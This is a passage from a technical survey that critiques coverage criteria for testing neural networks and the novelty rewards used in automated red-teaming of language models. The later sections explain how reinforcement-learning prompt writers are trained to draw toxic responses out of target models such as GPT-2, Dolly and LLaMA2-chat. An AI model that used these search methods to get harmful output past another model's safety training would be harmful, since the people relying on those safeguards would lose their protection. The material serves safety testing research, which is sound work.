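Neural coverage ranked the suites in the expected order. Only one of the 26 settings of rival criteria did the same, by a margin of one unit (25, 24 and 18). But the comparison doesn't control for suite size, since one of the shuffled suites is ten times larger than the others. Between the two equal-sized suites, 17 of the 26 rival settings also rank the real reviews higher. Most of neural coverage's advantage therefore comes from the low score it gives the very large, repetitive suite.

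Neural coverage rose twelvefold between the two shuffled suites, although both come from the same 100 reviews. An ordinary covariance barely changes with ten times as many samples from the same source. Neural coverage probably rose because its rule accepts only increases, so a longer run of inputs has more chances to push the score up.

Yuan and colleagues also reported that a search guided by neural coverage found more errors, and more varied ones, than searches guided by other criteria. This tests how well the criterion guides a search, which matters more for red-teaming than how well it ranks finished test suites.

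### The 2026 review

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined the criterion in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Their basic complaint is that adding a test can reduce neural coverage, which should never happen. If one neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two inputs, its variance is 100. Adding two more inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

Accepting only increases hides the problem but makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the ±5 inputs come first, the variance rises from 0 to 25, and the ±10 inputs then raise it to 62.5. If the ±10 inputs come first, the score reaches 100 and the ±5 inputs don't change it. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling each test set 20 times and recording how far the lowest score fell below the highest. The gap ranged from 0.84% to 4.22% on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and from 7.46% to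 10.42% on three ImageNet classifiers.

These drops are large compared with the changes the criterion is supposed to detect. In a two-neuron illustration by Yuan and colleagues, a few outliers raised the sum of the covariance entries from 13.2 to 13.4 (1.5%), while a new cluster of activations raised it from 13.2 to 14.6 (11%). The comparison is rough because the illustration and the ImageNet classifiers are different systems, but shuffling the tests could plausibly change the score as much as discovering a new kind of behaviour.

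Neural coverage also has no maximum, so a developer can't read it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still guide a program that generates tests. The lack of a maximum matters little for that use, because the program only needs to detect whether the score went up.

Two further objections concern the arithmetic. Summing absolute values discards the structure of the covariance matrix, so quite different patterns can receive the same score:

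$$\Sigma_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad \Sigma_2=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\0&4&0\\2&0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

In $\Sigma_1$ the neurons form a chain, each correlated with the next. In $\Sigma_2$ the outer two neurons are correlated and the middle one is independent. Both matrices sum to 16. The sum also counts every covariance twice and every variance once.

Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which measures the volume that the activations occupy. It is 56 for $\Sigma_1$ and 48 for $\Sigma_2$. In the clown example it rises from 0.037 to 0.0625 when the clown is added to the suite, so it correctly increases where neural coverage does not. The determinant takes more computation, and it is zero whenever a suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons, which rules it out for small suites and wide layers. It is also closely related to the geometric diversity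 that Aghababaeyan and colleagues computed from the pictures alone. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the determinant finds anything that geometric diversity misses.

The other arithmetical problem is that activations are much larger in some layers than in others. When Kim and colleagues broke the total down by layer, the last layer accounted for over 89% of it for every model and dataset. Neural coverage therefore mostly measures how widely the last layer's outputs vary. In a classifier, these outputs are the label scores, and if the model returns them, a tester can measure their spread without internal access. Reporting each layer separately would avoid the problem, but two test suites could then each lead on different layers, leaving no overall winner.

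### Disputed rankings

The review also challenged Yuan and colleagues' assumption that 10,000 varied photographs are more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs. Kim and colleagues compared the average activation patterns of such suites over 20 retrained CIFAR-10 models, using a standard measure of distance between distributions. Noisy copies of 100 random photographs differed from the full test set by only $5.87\times10^{-5}$, while copies of 100 photographs from a single cluster differed by $1.14\times10^{-2}$, about 200 times as much. In a second analysis, they sorted the test set into 40 clusters and found that 40 pictures, one from each, covered them all.

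These results show that a small set can match the average behaviour of a large one, but not that it contains the same errors. A hundred photographs can reproduce a network's typical activations and still omit nearly all the pictures the network mislabels, so the original ranking remains reasonable for finding faults in natural images.

There is a similar dispute over whether adversarial images help find faults. Yuan and colleagues added adversarial changes to 1,000 of 10,000 test images, kept only changes that did not alter the predicted label, and argued that the resulting suite should score lower than the full test set. Only neural coverage gave it a lower score. Kim and colleagues replied that such images lie close to the boundary between labels, where errors are likely to appear if a developer retrains the model. To test this, they made 101 copies of a CIFAR-10 model with deliberately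 planted training mistakes, called mutants, and counted how many each suite could distinguish from the original. The ordinary test set distinguished 44 and the altered images distinguished 46.

A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images are better. Kim and colleagues also describe altering the test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered only a tenth of it and gave the smaller size as part of their reason for the ranking. But the result shows that images causing no errors in one model can still expose faults in its variants, so the assumed ranking isn't reliable as ground truth.

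Planted mistakes, or mutants, are a better standard than assumed rankings because nobody chooses them with the coverage criterion in mind. The review by Kim and colleagues undermines the evidence for using neural coverage to grade test suites. But they did not check whether suites with higher coverage expose more mutants, so they did not measure how well coverage grades them. They considered the search experiment properly designed and did not repeat it.

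### Selecting the neurons that affect the label

Neural coverage, like plain neuron coverage, gives a neuron credit for its activity even if it has almost no effect on the label. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's decisions. It starts from the score of the network's chosen label and works backwards, sharing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it:

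$$R_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\phi(x,n_{ij})\,w_{ijk}}{\sum_{j'}\phi(x,n_{ij'})\,w_{ij'k}+\epsilon}\;R_{i+1,k}$$

$R_{ij}$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in layer $i$, $\phi(x,n_{ij})$ is its activation on input $x$, $w_{ijk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron with relevance 8 receives input from neuron A, with activation 2 and weight 3, and from neuron B, with activation 4 and weight 0.5. Their contributions are 6 and 2, so A receives relevance 6 and B receives 2, although B is twice as active. With an activation threshold of 3, a coverage criterion would count B as covered but not A.

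Gerasimou and colleagues ran this calculation on the training data, added up each neuron's relevance and kept the $m$ neurons with the highest totals, usually from the second-to-last layer. They then clustered each neuron's training activations with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar values. For each neuron they chose the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which is high when values lie close to others in their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. In their diversity experiments this gave between two and four clusters per neuron.

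Importance-driven coverage is the share of possible combinations of important neurons' clusters that the test suite reaches. If one important neuron has clusters centred on 0.1 and 0.9, and another has clusters centred on 0, 0.5 and 1, there are six combinations. An input that activates them at 0.8 and 0.4 is closest to the combination (0.9, 0.5), so it covers one of the six. Using only important neurons avoids weighting all neurons equally, and counting combinations means that a nose neuron and a red neuron both being high would count as a separate case.

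The number of combinations limits how many neurons the criterion can include. Two clusters for each of the 84 neurons in the second-to-last layer of LeNet-5 would give about $1.9\times10^{25}$ combinations. Gerasimou and colleagues used between 6 and 12 neurons, which gave 64 to 486 combinations with 6 neurons and 4,096 to 69,984 with 12. Each input covers exactly one combination, so a test set of 10,000 images can cover at most 14% of 69,984. Coverage can therefore keep rising as tests are added, but the score depends largely on $m$, the number of neurons chosen. For LeNet-4, a similar classifier, one test suite scored 65.8% with six neurons and 18.1% with ten.

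### Experiments on importance-driven coverage

To check that the selected neurons mattered, Gerasimou and colleagues altered up to 10% of the pixels in each test image, choosing the most relevant ones, and measured how far the activations moved. The table gives the average distance for the selected neurons and for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Network | Random neurons | Selected neurons |
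|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| LeNet-4 (digits) | 1.09 | 4.79 |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 0.93 | 4.18 |
| 20-layer network (CIFAR-10) | 47.22 | 112.03 |
| Dave-2 (steering a car) | 1.16 | 2.83 |

The selected neurons moved between two and four and a half times as far. But the researchers used the same relevance method to choose both the pixels and the neurons, so the method almost guarantees a strong link between them.

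A second experiment has the same weakness. The researchers added noise to the 2% most relevant pixels of each test image, or to an equal number of random pixels, and added the altered images to the original test set. Coverage was slightly higher with the relevant pixels for every network, for example 65.8% against 64.2% on LeNet-4 with six neurons. The network's confidence in its predictions also fell further when the noise hit relevant pixels, so the criterion does react more to changes that affect the model's output more. This is useful for a signal that should ignore irrelevant variation, but the experiment provides no evidence about faults.

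The researchers used adversarial images from four established attacks as faults and found that coverage rose when a suite included them. The attacks don't use the criterion, so these errors are independent of it, whereas the pixel experiments are not. The result is still open to Aghababaeyan and colleagues' objection to validating coverage criteria with adversarial images.

### Neuron path coverage

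Importance-driven coverage looks at one layer. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, extended the idea to the whole network and compared it to the paths that a program takes through its code. An earlier method, DeepPath, had also followed sequences of connected neurons, but without asking whether they affected the decision. Neuron path coverage uses relevance to build each path, in four steps:

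1. For each training image, it ranks the neurons in every layer by relevance and keeps the top ones until their combined relevance exceeds a share $\alpha$ of the label's score. The selected neurons in all the layers form the image's critical decision path.
2. For each label, it sorts the paths of the images that received that label into $k$ clusters.
3. It merges each cluster into one abstract path by keeping the neurons that appear in more than a share $\beta$ of the cluster's paths.
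4. It compares each test input's path with every abstract path for the label that the network predicts, layer by layer.

The comparison uses the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If an input's critical neurons in a layer are {1, 2, 5} and the abstract path has {1, 2, 3, 4}, the similarity is 2/5 = 0.4. For structure-based neuron path coverage, Xie and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal buckets and count how many the suite reaches, over all labels, clusters and layers. A second version, activation-based neuron path coverage, measures how far the activations along the path are from those of the most similar training image.

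They checked the paths by setting neurons to zero and counting how many predictions changed. The table shows the settings they chose for each model. For the last column, they set only the most relevant fifth of the neurons on each path to zero.

| Model and data | Share of neurons on the path | Predictions changed, path removed | Predictions changed, all other neurons removed | Predictions changed, top fifth of path removed |
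|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% | 99.1% |
| SADL-2, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% | 9.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% | 97.9% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% | 100% |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

The fourth column is the most informative. In the four smaller-image models, Xie and colleagues could disable more than three quarters of the neurons and leave almost every prediction unchanged. Removing the path is a weaker test, since switching off a network's strongest contributors would disrupt most predictions, and Xie and colleagues did not compare it with switching off an equal number of highly active neurons. Even so, the paths clearly matter to the decision. They also vary in sensible ways. For example, one of the MNIST clusters for the digit 4 contained fours that looked like nines.

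To test whether coverage responds to errors, Xie and colleagues started with 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with misclassified ones, keeping the suite the same size. They did this with natural errors and with adversarial images, five times each. Both versions of path coverage tended to rise with the number of errors, and did so more consistently than six rival criteria. This is the best-designed experiment in the papers that proposed these criteria, because it fixes the suite size and includes natural errors, which the network makes without help from the method. However, the researchers counted wrong labels without grouping them into distinct faults, and they reported only rescaled trends, so the size of the effect is unclear.

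### Path coverage and the variety of labels

Xie and colleagues also asked whether coverage was higher for suites whose predictions were spread more evenly over the labels, a property called output impartiality. For each of four models, they used an adversarial attack tool to generate 48 to 171 suites, and they calculated the correlation between coverage and impartiality for suites of 100 and 500 images. The table gives the average over the four models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

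| Criterion | Suites of 100 | Suites of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-driven coverage | 0.30 (−0.36 to 0.91) | 0.23 (−0.71 to 0.93) |
| Activation-based path coverage | 0.30 (−0.24 to 0.96) | 0.49 (0.14 to 0.91) |
| Structure-based path coverage | 0.61 (−0.06 to 0.99) | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.97) |

The published averages for activation-based path coverage are 0.601 and 0.893, but the figures for the four individual models average 0.30 and 0.49. With the corrected averages, activation-based path coverage does no better than importance-driven coverage on the smaller suites.

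The high correlation for structure-based path coverage comes partly from how the criterion is defined. Each label has its own set of buckets, and an input can only reach the buckets of the label that the network predicts. If a network has ten labels and gives every image in a test suite the same label, the suite can't cover more than a tenth of the buckets. Spreading the predictions over more labels raises the maximum possible coverage. The variety of predicted labels is also easy to measure directly, and it doesn't show whether the labels are wrong.

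An input reaches at most one bucket for each layer of each abstract path, so with ten labels and the 200 buckets that Xie and colleagues used, 1,000 images can cover at most 50% of the buckets. Coverage therefore won't saturate quickly, but it depends on suite size as strongly as the older criteria do.

### Correlation, cause and intervention

Two neurons can vary together because one drives the other or because a third neuron drives both. Neural coverage counts both cases the same way. Causality-aware coverage, proposed in 2023, is meant to distinguish them. Kim and colleagues describe it as using statistical independence tests to capture causal relationships between neurons.

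Suppose neuron A affects B, and B affects C, with no direct link from A to C. Over a whole test suite, A and C will be correlated. If a tester looks only at inputs that give B the same activation, the correlation disappears, which suggests that A affects C only through B. But the correlation would also disappear if B were the common cause of A and C. In a network that passes information one way, the order of the layers removes some of this ambiguity, since a later neuron can't influence an earlier one.

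A tester with white-box access can also intervene on neurons, which usually gives stronger evidence than an independence test. Xie and colleagues, for example, set neurons to zero and observed the effect on the prediction directly. Intervening on many neurons takes a lot of computation, though, and setting a neuron to zero can put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

Knowing the causes of a decision also doesn't show which of them lead to errors. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) adapted a debugging technique that compares passing and failing runs of a program and ranks code as more suspicious if mostly failing runs execute it. They applied the same kind of ranking to neurons that relevance propagation marked as critical, and joined the suspicious neurons into paths. They then generated new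 inputs by gradient ascent, activating a path's neurons in sequence while keeping the earlier ones active.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best version of the path method reached a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault, an earlier method that treats suspicious neurons individually. A version of the path method that used ordinary gradient ascent reached 60.61%, which suggests that how the search activates a path matters at least as much as which path is chosen. Hashemifar and colleagues also found that coverage of critical paths correlated positively with the number of failed tests.

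This correlation is weaker evidence for coverage than it appears. The method identifies suspicious paths from inputs the network has already failed on, so the selection itself accounts for some of the link between those paths and further failures. The generated inputs are also artificial. The study better supports using internal states as a directed signal. Once a tester knows which states accompany failures, pushing inputs towards those states produces more failures. The study provides little evidence on whether exploring new paths without that knowledge would find unfamiliar kinds of fault.

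### Outside tests

Few researchers without a competing method have tested these criteria. Xie and colleagues reimplemented importance-driven coverage, which had existed only for another software framework, and found that it rose less steadily than their own criteria as they added errors to a test suite. They used 12 important neurons, which is within the range used in the original work, but they had an interest in the result and note that their version may not match the original exactly. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) lists neuron path coverage among existing criteria and reports that ordering tests by coverage was ineffective, slow and resource-intensive. That finding concerns coverage criteria as a group, and the paper also promotes a rival method. Yuan and colleagues left neuron path coverage out of their comparison because it needs the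 model's weights and gradients and works only on models that assign labels, while neural coverage needs only neuron outputs.

Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, who co-wrote the 2026 review, had earlier helped to devise surprise coverage, which Yuan and colleagues compared with neural coverage, so the review isn't neutral either. Its shuffling and layer results are still the clearest outside findings on any of these measures, because they don't depend on comparing neural coverage with a rival. Kim and colleagues also propose two fairer tests than the assumed rankings. Researchers could build a sequence of suites, each containing the one before, and measure how strongly a criterion responds as the suites improve. They could also use the criterion in a test generator and count the real or planted faults the generator finds. Because nested suites differ in size, the first test would also need a comparison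 with suites enlarged by the same number of random inputs.

Relevance-based criteria would also be harder to apply to language models than to classifiers. Relevance propagation starts from one score, that of the label the classifier chose. A language model chooses a new token at every step, and whether an answer is unsafe usually depends on many tokens together. A tester would first have to decide which output to trace back, and would already be assuming something about what the fault looks like in making that choice.

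## Novelty in activation space as a search signal

Most of the criteria so far count neurons or add up how widely their activations vary. Researchers have also treated an input's activations as the coordinates of a point and measured its distance from the points of earlier inputs. An input far from all of them counts as new. This method needs no threshold for individual neurons, and it responds to combinations of neurons because each combination of activation values is a different point.

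### The nearest-neighbour rule

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, built a fuzzer for neural networks on this idea. It runs the usual fuzzing loop but stores activation vectors instead of a map of executed edges. If $a(x)$ is the activation vector of input $x$ and $C$ is the corpus, the fuzzer keeps $x$ when

$$\min_{c\in C}\lVert a(x)-a(c)\rVert_2 > L$$

The left side is the straight-line distance to the nearest stored vector, and $L$ is a distance that the tester chooses. DeepXplore's hypothetical clown shows how the rule works. As before, one neuron responds to noses and one to red, and five pictures arrive in the order shown in the table.

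| Picture | (nose, red) | $L=0.2$ | $L=0.9$ | $L=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (1, 0) | kept | kept | kept |
| Red car | (0, 1) | kept | kept | kept |
| Blue car | (0, 0) | kept | kept | discarded |
| Second face | (0.9, 0.2) | kept | discarded | discarded |
| Clown | (1, 1) | kept | kept | discarded |

At $L=0.9$ the rule works as a tester would want, keeping the clown, which plain neuron coverage missed, and dropping the second face, which lies only 0.22 from the first. A small enough $L$ keeps every input, and a large enough one drops the clown. The result also depends on the order of the inputs. At $L=1.2$, if the blue car arrives first, the fuzzer discards the face and the red car but keeps the clown.

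Odena and Goodfellow wanted a signal that a few inputs could not exhaust. They cite a finding that 25 random digit images activate nearly every neuron of a classifier when any positive output counts. Requiring each new activation vector to lie at least $L$ from earlier ones lets many more inputs count as new. In a square ten times as wide as $L$, about 100 points can lie at least $L$ apart, and in a ten-dimensional cube of the same width, about ten billion can.

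The corpus takes more memory than AFL's 64-kilobyte map. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, takes about 8 kilobytes, so storing one for each of a million prompts takes about 8 gigabytes. That is modest compared with the resources needed to run a language model, and approximate nearest-neighbour search keeps lookups fast. Odena and Goodfellow also found that they could often track only the logits (the scores a network computes just before its answer) or the layer before them.

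### TensorFuzz against random search

They compared the fuzzer with random search on three kinds of fault. In the first experiment, they trained a digit classifier that contained deliberately unsafe arithmetic, so that rare inputs could make it output "not a number", an error value. No image in the MNIST dataset triggered the error. The fuzzer triggered it in all ten of its runs, while random search never did in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

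In the second experiment, the fuzzer searched for images on which a digit classifier disagreed with a compressed copy that used 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer could change each pixel by at most 0.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and it found a disagreement for 70% of its starting images. Random search found none with the same number of mutations. The accompanying plot shows ten runs, so the 70% may be based on as few as ten images.

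The third experiment is the closest to red-teaming. Odena and Goodfellow trained a small LSTM to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, then searched for inputs that made it repeat a word many times in a row or produce any of ten forbidden words. The fuzzer inserted, deleted or replaced random characters in the opening text and used the network's hidden state after reading that text as its coverage signal. After 24 hours, both the fuzzer and random search had made the model repeat words. The fuzzer had also made it produce six of the ten forbidden words, compared with one for random search. They ran each method once, so chance could account for part of the gap.

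In the studies of image classifiers, coverage-guided search found fewer errors than gradient methods. TensorFuzz did well at finding inputs that make a network output "not a number". Odena and Goodfellow point out that this fault has no obvious gradient, because nothing measures how close an ordinary output is to "not a number". A red-teamer with only a yes-or-no judge has the same problem when a model refuses, because the judge doesn't measure how close the prompt came to working.

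Some of the fuzzer's advantage over random search may come from storing mutated inputs rather than from preferring novel ones. A fuzzer that stores its mutated inputs can drift further from its starting points with every round, even if it chooses which ones to store at random, and Odena and Goodfellow describe no control that does this.

### Surprise relative to the training data

TensorFuzz compares an input with earlier test inputs. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) instead compared it with the training data in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, reasoning that a network is more likely to fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. They defined this difference, which they called surprise, in two ways.

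The likelihood form estimates how densely the training activations crowd around the new input's activations, then takes the negative logarithm:

$$LSA(x)=-\log\left(\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}K\big(a(x)-a(t)\big)\right)$$

$T$ is the training set, and $K$ is a bell-shaped function that peaks when the two vectors are equal. Suppose $K$ is the standard normal density and one neuron had activations of 0 and 2 on two training images. A new image with activation 1 has a surprise of 1.42, and one with activation 4 has a surprise of 3.61.

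The distance form works only for classifiers. It finds the nearest training input with the same predicted label, then the training input nearest to that one with a different label, and divides the two distances:

$$DSA(x)=\frac{\lVert a(x)-a(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert a(x_a)-a(x_b)\rVert}$$

If the network labels a picture a cat, its surprise is 3/4 = 0.75 when the nearest training cat $x_a$ is 3 units from the picture and the training dog $x_b$ nearest to $x_a$ is 4 units from $x_a$. A picture 1 unit from the same cat has a surprise of 0.25.

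Kim, Feldt and Yoo grade a test suite by dividing the range of surprise from 0 to an upper limit $U$ into $n$ buckets and reporting the share of buckets the suite reaches. Each input reaches at most one bucket, so with their 1,000 buckets a suite needs at least 1,000 inputs for full coverage. They set $U$ by hand because surprise has no upper bound. For the likelihood form, their limits ranged from 5 for a steering network to 2,000 for a digit classifier.

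Classifiers made more mistakes on ordinary test images with high surprise, and adversarial images tended to be more surprising than ordinary ones. The ROC-AUC score measures how well surprise separated adversarial from ordinary images, with 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. The distance form of surprise, computed over all neurons, scored 97% to 99% on MNIST and 72% to 93% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

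These results varied greatly with the choice of layer. In one CIFAR-10 layer, the likelihood form scored 99.7% against one attack and 51.9% against a close variant. On MNIST, its score against another attack fell from 99.5% in the first layer to 38.0% in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial images were less surprising than real ones. A tester who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect has no reliable way to choose the layer in advance.

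Surprise also helped to choose images for retraining, though not consistently. The researchers retrained models on 100 adversarial or synthetic images drawn from narrower or wider ranges of surprise, and the widest range gave the best result in 13 of 23 set-ups. Their headline figure, a 77.5% relative improvement, was a rise in accuracy on the adversarial images from roughly 16% to under 30%.

### Re-examinations of surprise

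Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, rewrote the method, tested it on 100 separately trained copies of one digit classifier, and confirmed that surprise detects unusual inputs. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for adversarial images and for images with realistic damage such as altered contrast.

| Form of surprise | Adversarial images | Damaged images |
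|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.971 | 0.835 |
| Likelihood | 0.924 | 0.779 |

They also found that the likelihood form's score on adversarial images ranged from 0.882 to 0.963 across the 100 copies, which differed only in random details of training such as their starting weights. They recommend averaging over several trained models, which is practical for a digit classifier but not for a large language model, because each one is expensive to train and developers release only one version.

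The slow computation was easier to fix. The original program took 4 minutes 44 seconds on a laptop to compute the distance form for 10,000 images, and their version took 13 seconds. Using a random third of the training data lowered the detection score by less than 1%.

These experiments measure whether surprise separates altered images from unaltered ones, regardless of whether the classifier labelled them correctly. Aghababaeyan and colleagues provide better evidence on natural errors. They drew test suites of equal size and found only a weak and mostly insignificant correlation between surprise coverage and faults. This is compatible with the finding that surprising images are harder to classify, because a suite gains surprise coverage for every bucket it reaches, including the unsurprising ones where errors are rare. Surprise coverage can therefore discard much of the information in the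 scores of individual images.

Neither form is easy to apply to language models. Both need the training set, which for a large model contains trillions of tokens, and outside testers rarely have it. The distance form also needs class labels, which open-ended text lacks. TensorFuzz's rule avoids both problems because it compares prompts only with one another. Researchers have since applied it to large models, as the next section describes.

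### Novelty of text in red-teaming

Red-teaming researchers have mostly measured the novelty of a prompt's wording or meaning, rather than of the target's activations. They need a novelty measure when they train the prompt writer by reinforcement learning and reward it each time the judge scores an answer as unsafe. Once the writer finds a few prompts that work, it gets the most reward by repeating them, so it stops exploring.

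Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for prompts unlike those the prompt-writing model had already produced, using two measures of similarity.

Self-BLEU measures how much a prompt's wording overlaps with the writer's own earlier prompts. It uses BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, which counts how many short word sequences in a sentence also occur in a set of reference sentences. For example, three of the four pairs of neighbouring words in "How do I bake bread" also occur in "How do I bake cake", so the overlap in pairs is 75%. The full score combines several sequence lengths. "Give me a sourdough recipe" shares no pairs with either question, although it asks for much the same thing as the first.

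Sentence-embedding distance is meant to catch such paraphrases. A separate encoder network turns each prompt into a vector, and sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Hong and colleagues reward a prompt for low similarity to earlier ones:

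$$B_{cos}(x)=-\sum_{x'\in\mathcal X}\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x')\rVert}$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder and $\mathcal X$ is the set of all prompts the writer has produced so far. The full reward is the judge's score plus these two terms and a bonus for randomness, minus a penalty for drifting too far from an ordinary language model. The penalty discourages gibberish.

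They tested the method with GPT-2, a 137-million-parameter model, as the prompt writer. On a text-continuation task, the method drew out about as many toxic responses as reinforcement learning without the novelty terms, and its prompts were more varied. On two instruction-following targets, one of them the seven-billion-parameter Dolly, it drew out more toxic responses with more varied prompts. Raising the randomness of the writer's sampling did not produce the same variety, and a stronger penalty for drifting from ordinary text increased variety but reduced the number of toxic responses.

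Some of the gain in variety is to be expected, because Hong and colleagues measured diversity with the same two kinds of metric that they had rewarded. They did not group the successful prompts into distinct faults. The increase in toxic responses from the instruction-following targets is stronger evidence, because it does not measure novelty.

They also found 196 prompts that made LLaMA2-7b-chat give responses a classifier labelled toxic, even though the model had been trained to avoid them. The four examples in the main text cast doubt on that number. In one, the model calls college football an activity that isn't real, and in another it tells the user that a language model can't become a doctor. The classifier gave these four answers toxicity probabilities between 51% and 94%. They are confused and occasionally patronising, but few readers would call them dangerous. A search that rewards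 novelty also finds new kinds of classifier error and counts them as successes.

### Later novelty rewards

*DiveR-CT* (2024) still rewards unusual prompts but balances the training goals differently. According to *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), DiveR-CT compares each prompt only with its nearest neighbours among the earlier prompts, and it treats gibberish as a constraint instead of one more term in a weighted sum. CALM, which Zheng helped to develop, gives a novelty reward after every token of a prompt, not only at the end.

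Zheng and colleagues reimplemented five of these methods in the same reinforcement-learning code, ran each with three random seeds and gave each 50,000 queries. DiveR-CT was better than the original curiosity method at drawing out toxic responses while keeping its prompts within the gibberish limit. CALM performed about as well as the methods that reward whole prompts, and found toxic responses sooner than DiveR-CT but with less variety. None of the five exceeded 0.5 on a combined score for toxicity and diversity.

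They also built a sixth method, which rewards a prompt based on its distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among earlier prompts. This is close to TensorFuzz's rule, but it uses a separate sentence encoder instead of the tested network to represent the prompts. The new method beat the curiosity method and DiveR-CT by a wide margin on text continuation but only matched them on instruction following. The same distance supplied the diversity half of the combined score, so the new method was trained on part of the metric used to evaluate it.

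All of these runs used GPT-2 as both writer and target, and one task used a version trained to follow instructions. GPT-2 has no refusal training, so the ranking of the methods might change on a well-defended model.

### The target's own embeddings

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, used the target model's activations twice to measure novelty. First, to survey what GPT-2-xl (1.5 billion parameters) tends to write, they sampled 80,000 sentences, clustered them by the last layer's activations at each sentence's final token, and drew equally from every cluster. They then trained a classifier for toxic text on labels for this sample.

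The second use was as a reward. They trained a prompt writer to produce prompts that led to toxic completions, and added a diversity term to the reward based on how far apart the target's embeddings of the prompts in each training batch were. An average of 31% of completions were toxic across two runs, compared with under 1% without prompting. When they removed the diversity term, the prompt writer converged on prompts made almost entirely of two common words, and none of the completions were toxic.

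That is a large effect, but it comes from comparing a diversity reward with none. Results on their second target, a version of GPT-3, suggest that the source of the embeddings may matter less. Outsiders could not access its activations, so Casper and colleagues used embeddings from a separate text encoder instead. Without the diversity term, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. With it, the prompts varied in wording but were almost always about American politics, and they acknowledge that some repetition remained.

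Later comparisons did not test the reward in its original form, as the table shows.

| Version | Text that is embedded | Encoder | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Prompt | Target model, or an outside encoder for GPT-3 | Same batch |
| Baseline in Hong and colleagues | Target's response | Target model | Other responses |
| Baseline in Zheng and colleagues | Target's response | Outside sentence encoder | Same batch |
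| Curiosity reward of Hong and colleagues | Prompt | Outside sentence encoder, plus Self-BLEU | All earlier prompts |

Hong and colleagues found that their curiosity reward produced more varied prompts than the response-based baseline. They noted that a prompt writer can get varied responses from prompts it has already used many times. This is a fair criticism of rewarding varied responses, but it doesn't apply to rewarding novelty in the target's embeddings of the prompts. Zheng and colleagues also based their version of the reward on responses, because the original paper gave no formula for it. So neither study compares novelty in the target's activations with novelty in text.

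A direct comparison would change only the encoder and keep the same writer, judge, number of queries and record of earlier prompts. If the target's hidden states led to more distinct faults than an ordinary sentence encoder, that would justify the white-box access they require. Results from image classifiers give some reason to doubt that hidden states would do better, since the diversity of the images predicted faults better than neuron coverage did.

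### Unusual text and new activations

The main objection to novelty as a signal is that nearly any unusual text produces new activations. Odena and Goodfellow recognized this problem for raw activation vectors, so they required new vectors to be a minimum distance from earlier ones. This works only if harmless changes to the text move the activations less than important ones do.

Distance is often a poor measure of novelty in a high-dimensional activation space. Suppose one direction in the hidden state tracks how close the target is to answering a harmful request, and a promising prompt moves the state by 1 along it. A change of style, such as archaic spelling, might shift 100 other directions by only 0.2 each, but together these shifts move the state by $\sqrt{100\times0.2^2}=2$, twice as far as the promising prompt does. Any distance threshold low enough to admit the promising prompt will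 also admit style changes like this one.

A similar problem appears in the image studies. Kim, Feldt and Yoo found that the most surprising synthetic road scenes were also the hardest for a person to recognise, and they warned that an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, as a traffic sign is to a classifier of animals. Novelty measured on text has this weakness too, since random characters overlap with no earlier prompt. Zheng and colleagues' code either penalises gibberish or limits it for every method.

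The objection is most damaging when novelty is the only goal, or when a tester uses it to grade a finished set of prompts, because nonsense prompts could then score well. It matters less when a judge also rewards unsafe answers, because novelty then only has to stop the writer from repeating itself. A crude measure was enough for this in the experiments of Casper and colleagues. Testers can also limit which inputs the search may propose. Odena and Goodfellow restricted their pixel changes so that the digits would stay recognisable, and a red-teaming search could likewise accept only fluent prompts that keep the original request.

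Another remedy is to measure distance in fewer dimensions, chosen to leave out style. A tester could use the logits, a few directions linked to safety, or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each choice brings back an assumption about where faults show up, so the measure would miss any fault that appears only in the dimensions left out.

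## Neuron and layer criteria tested on language models

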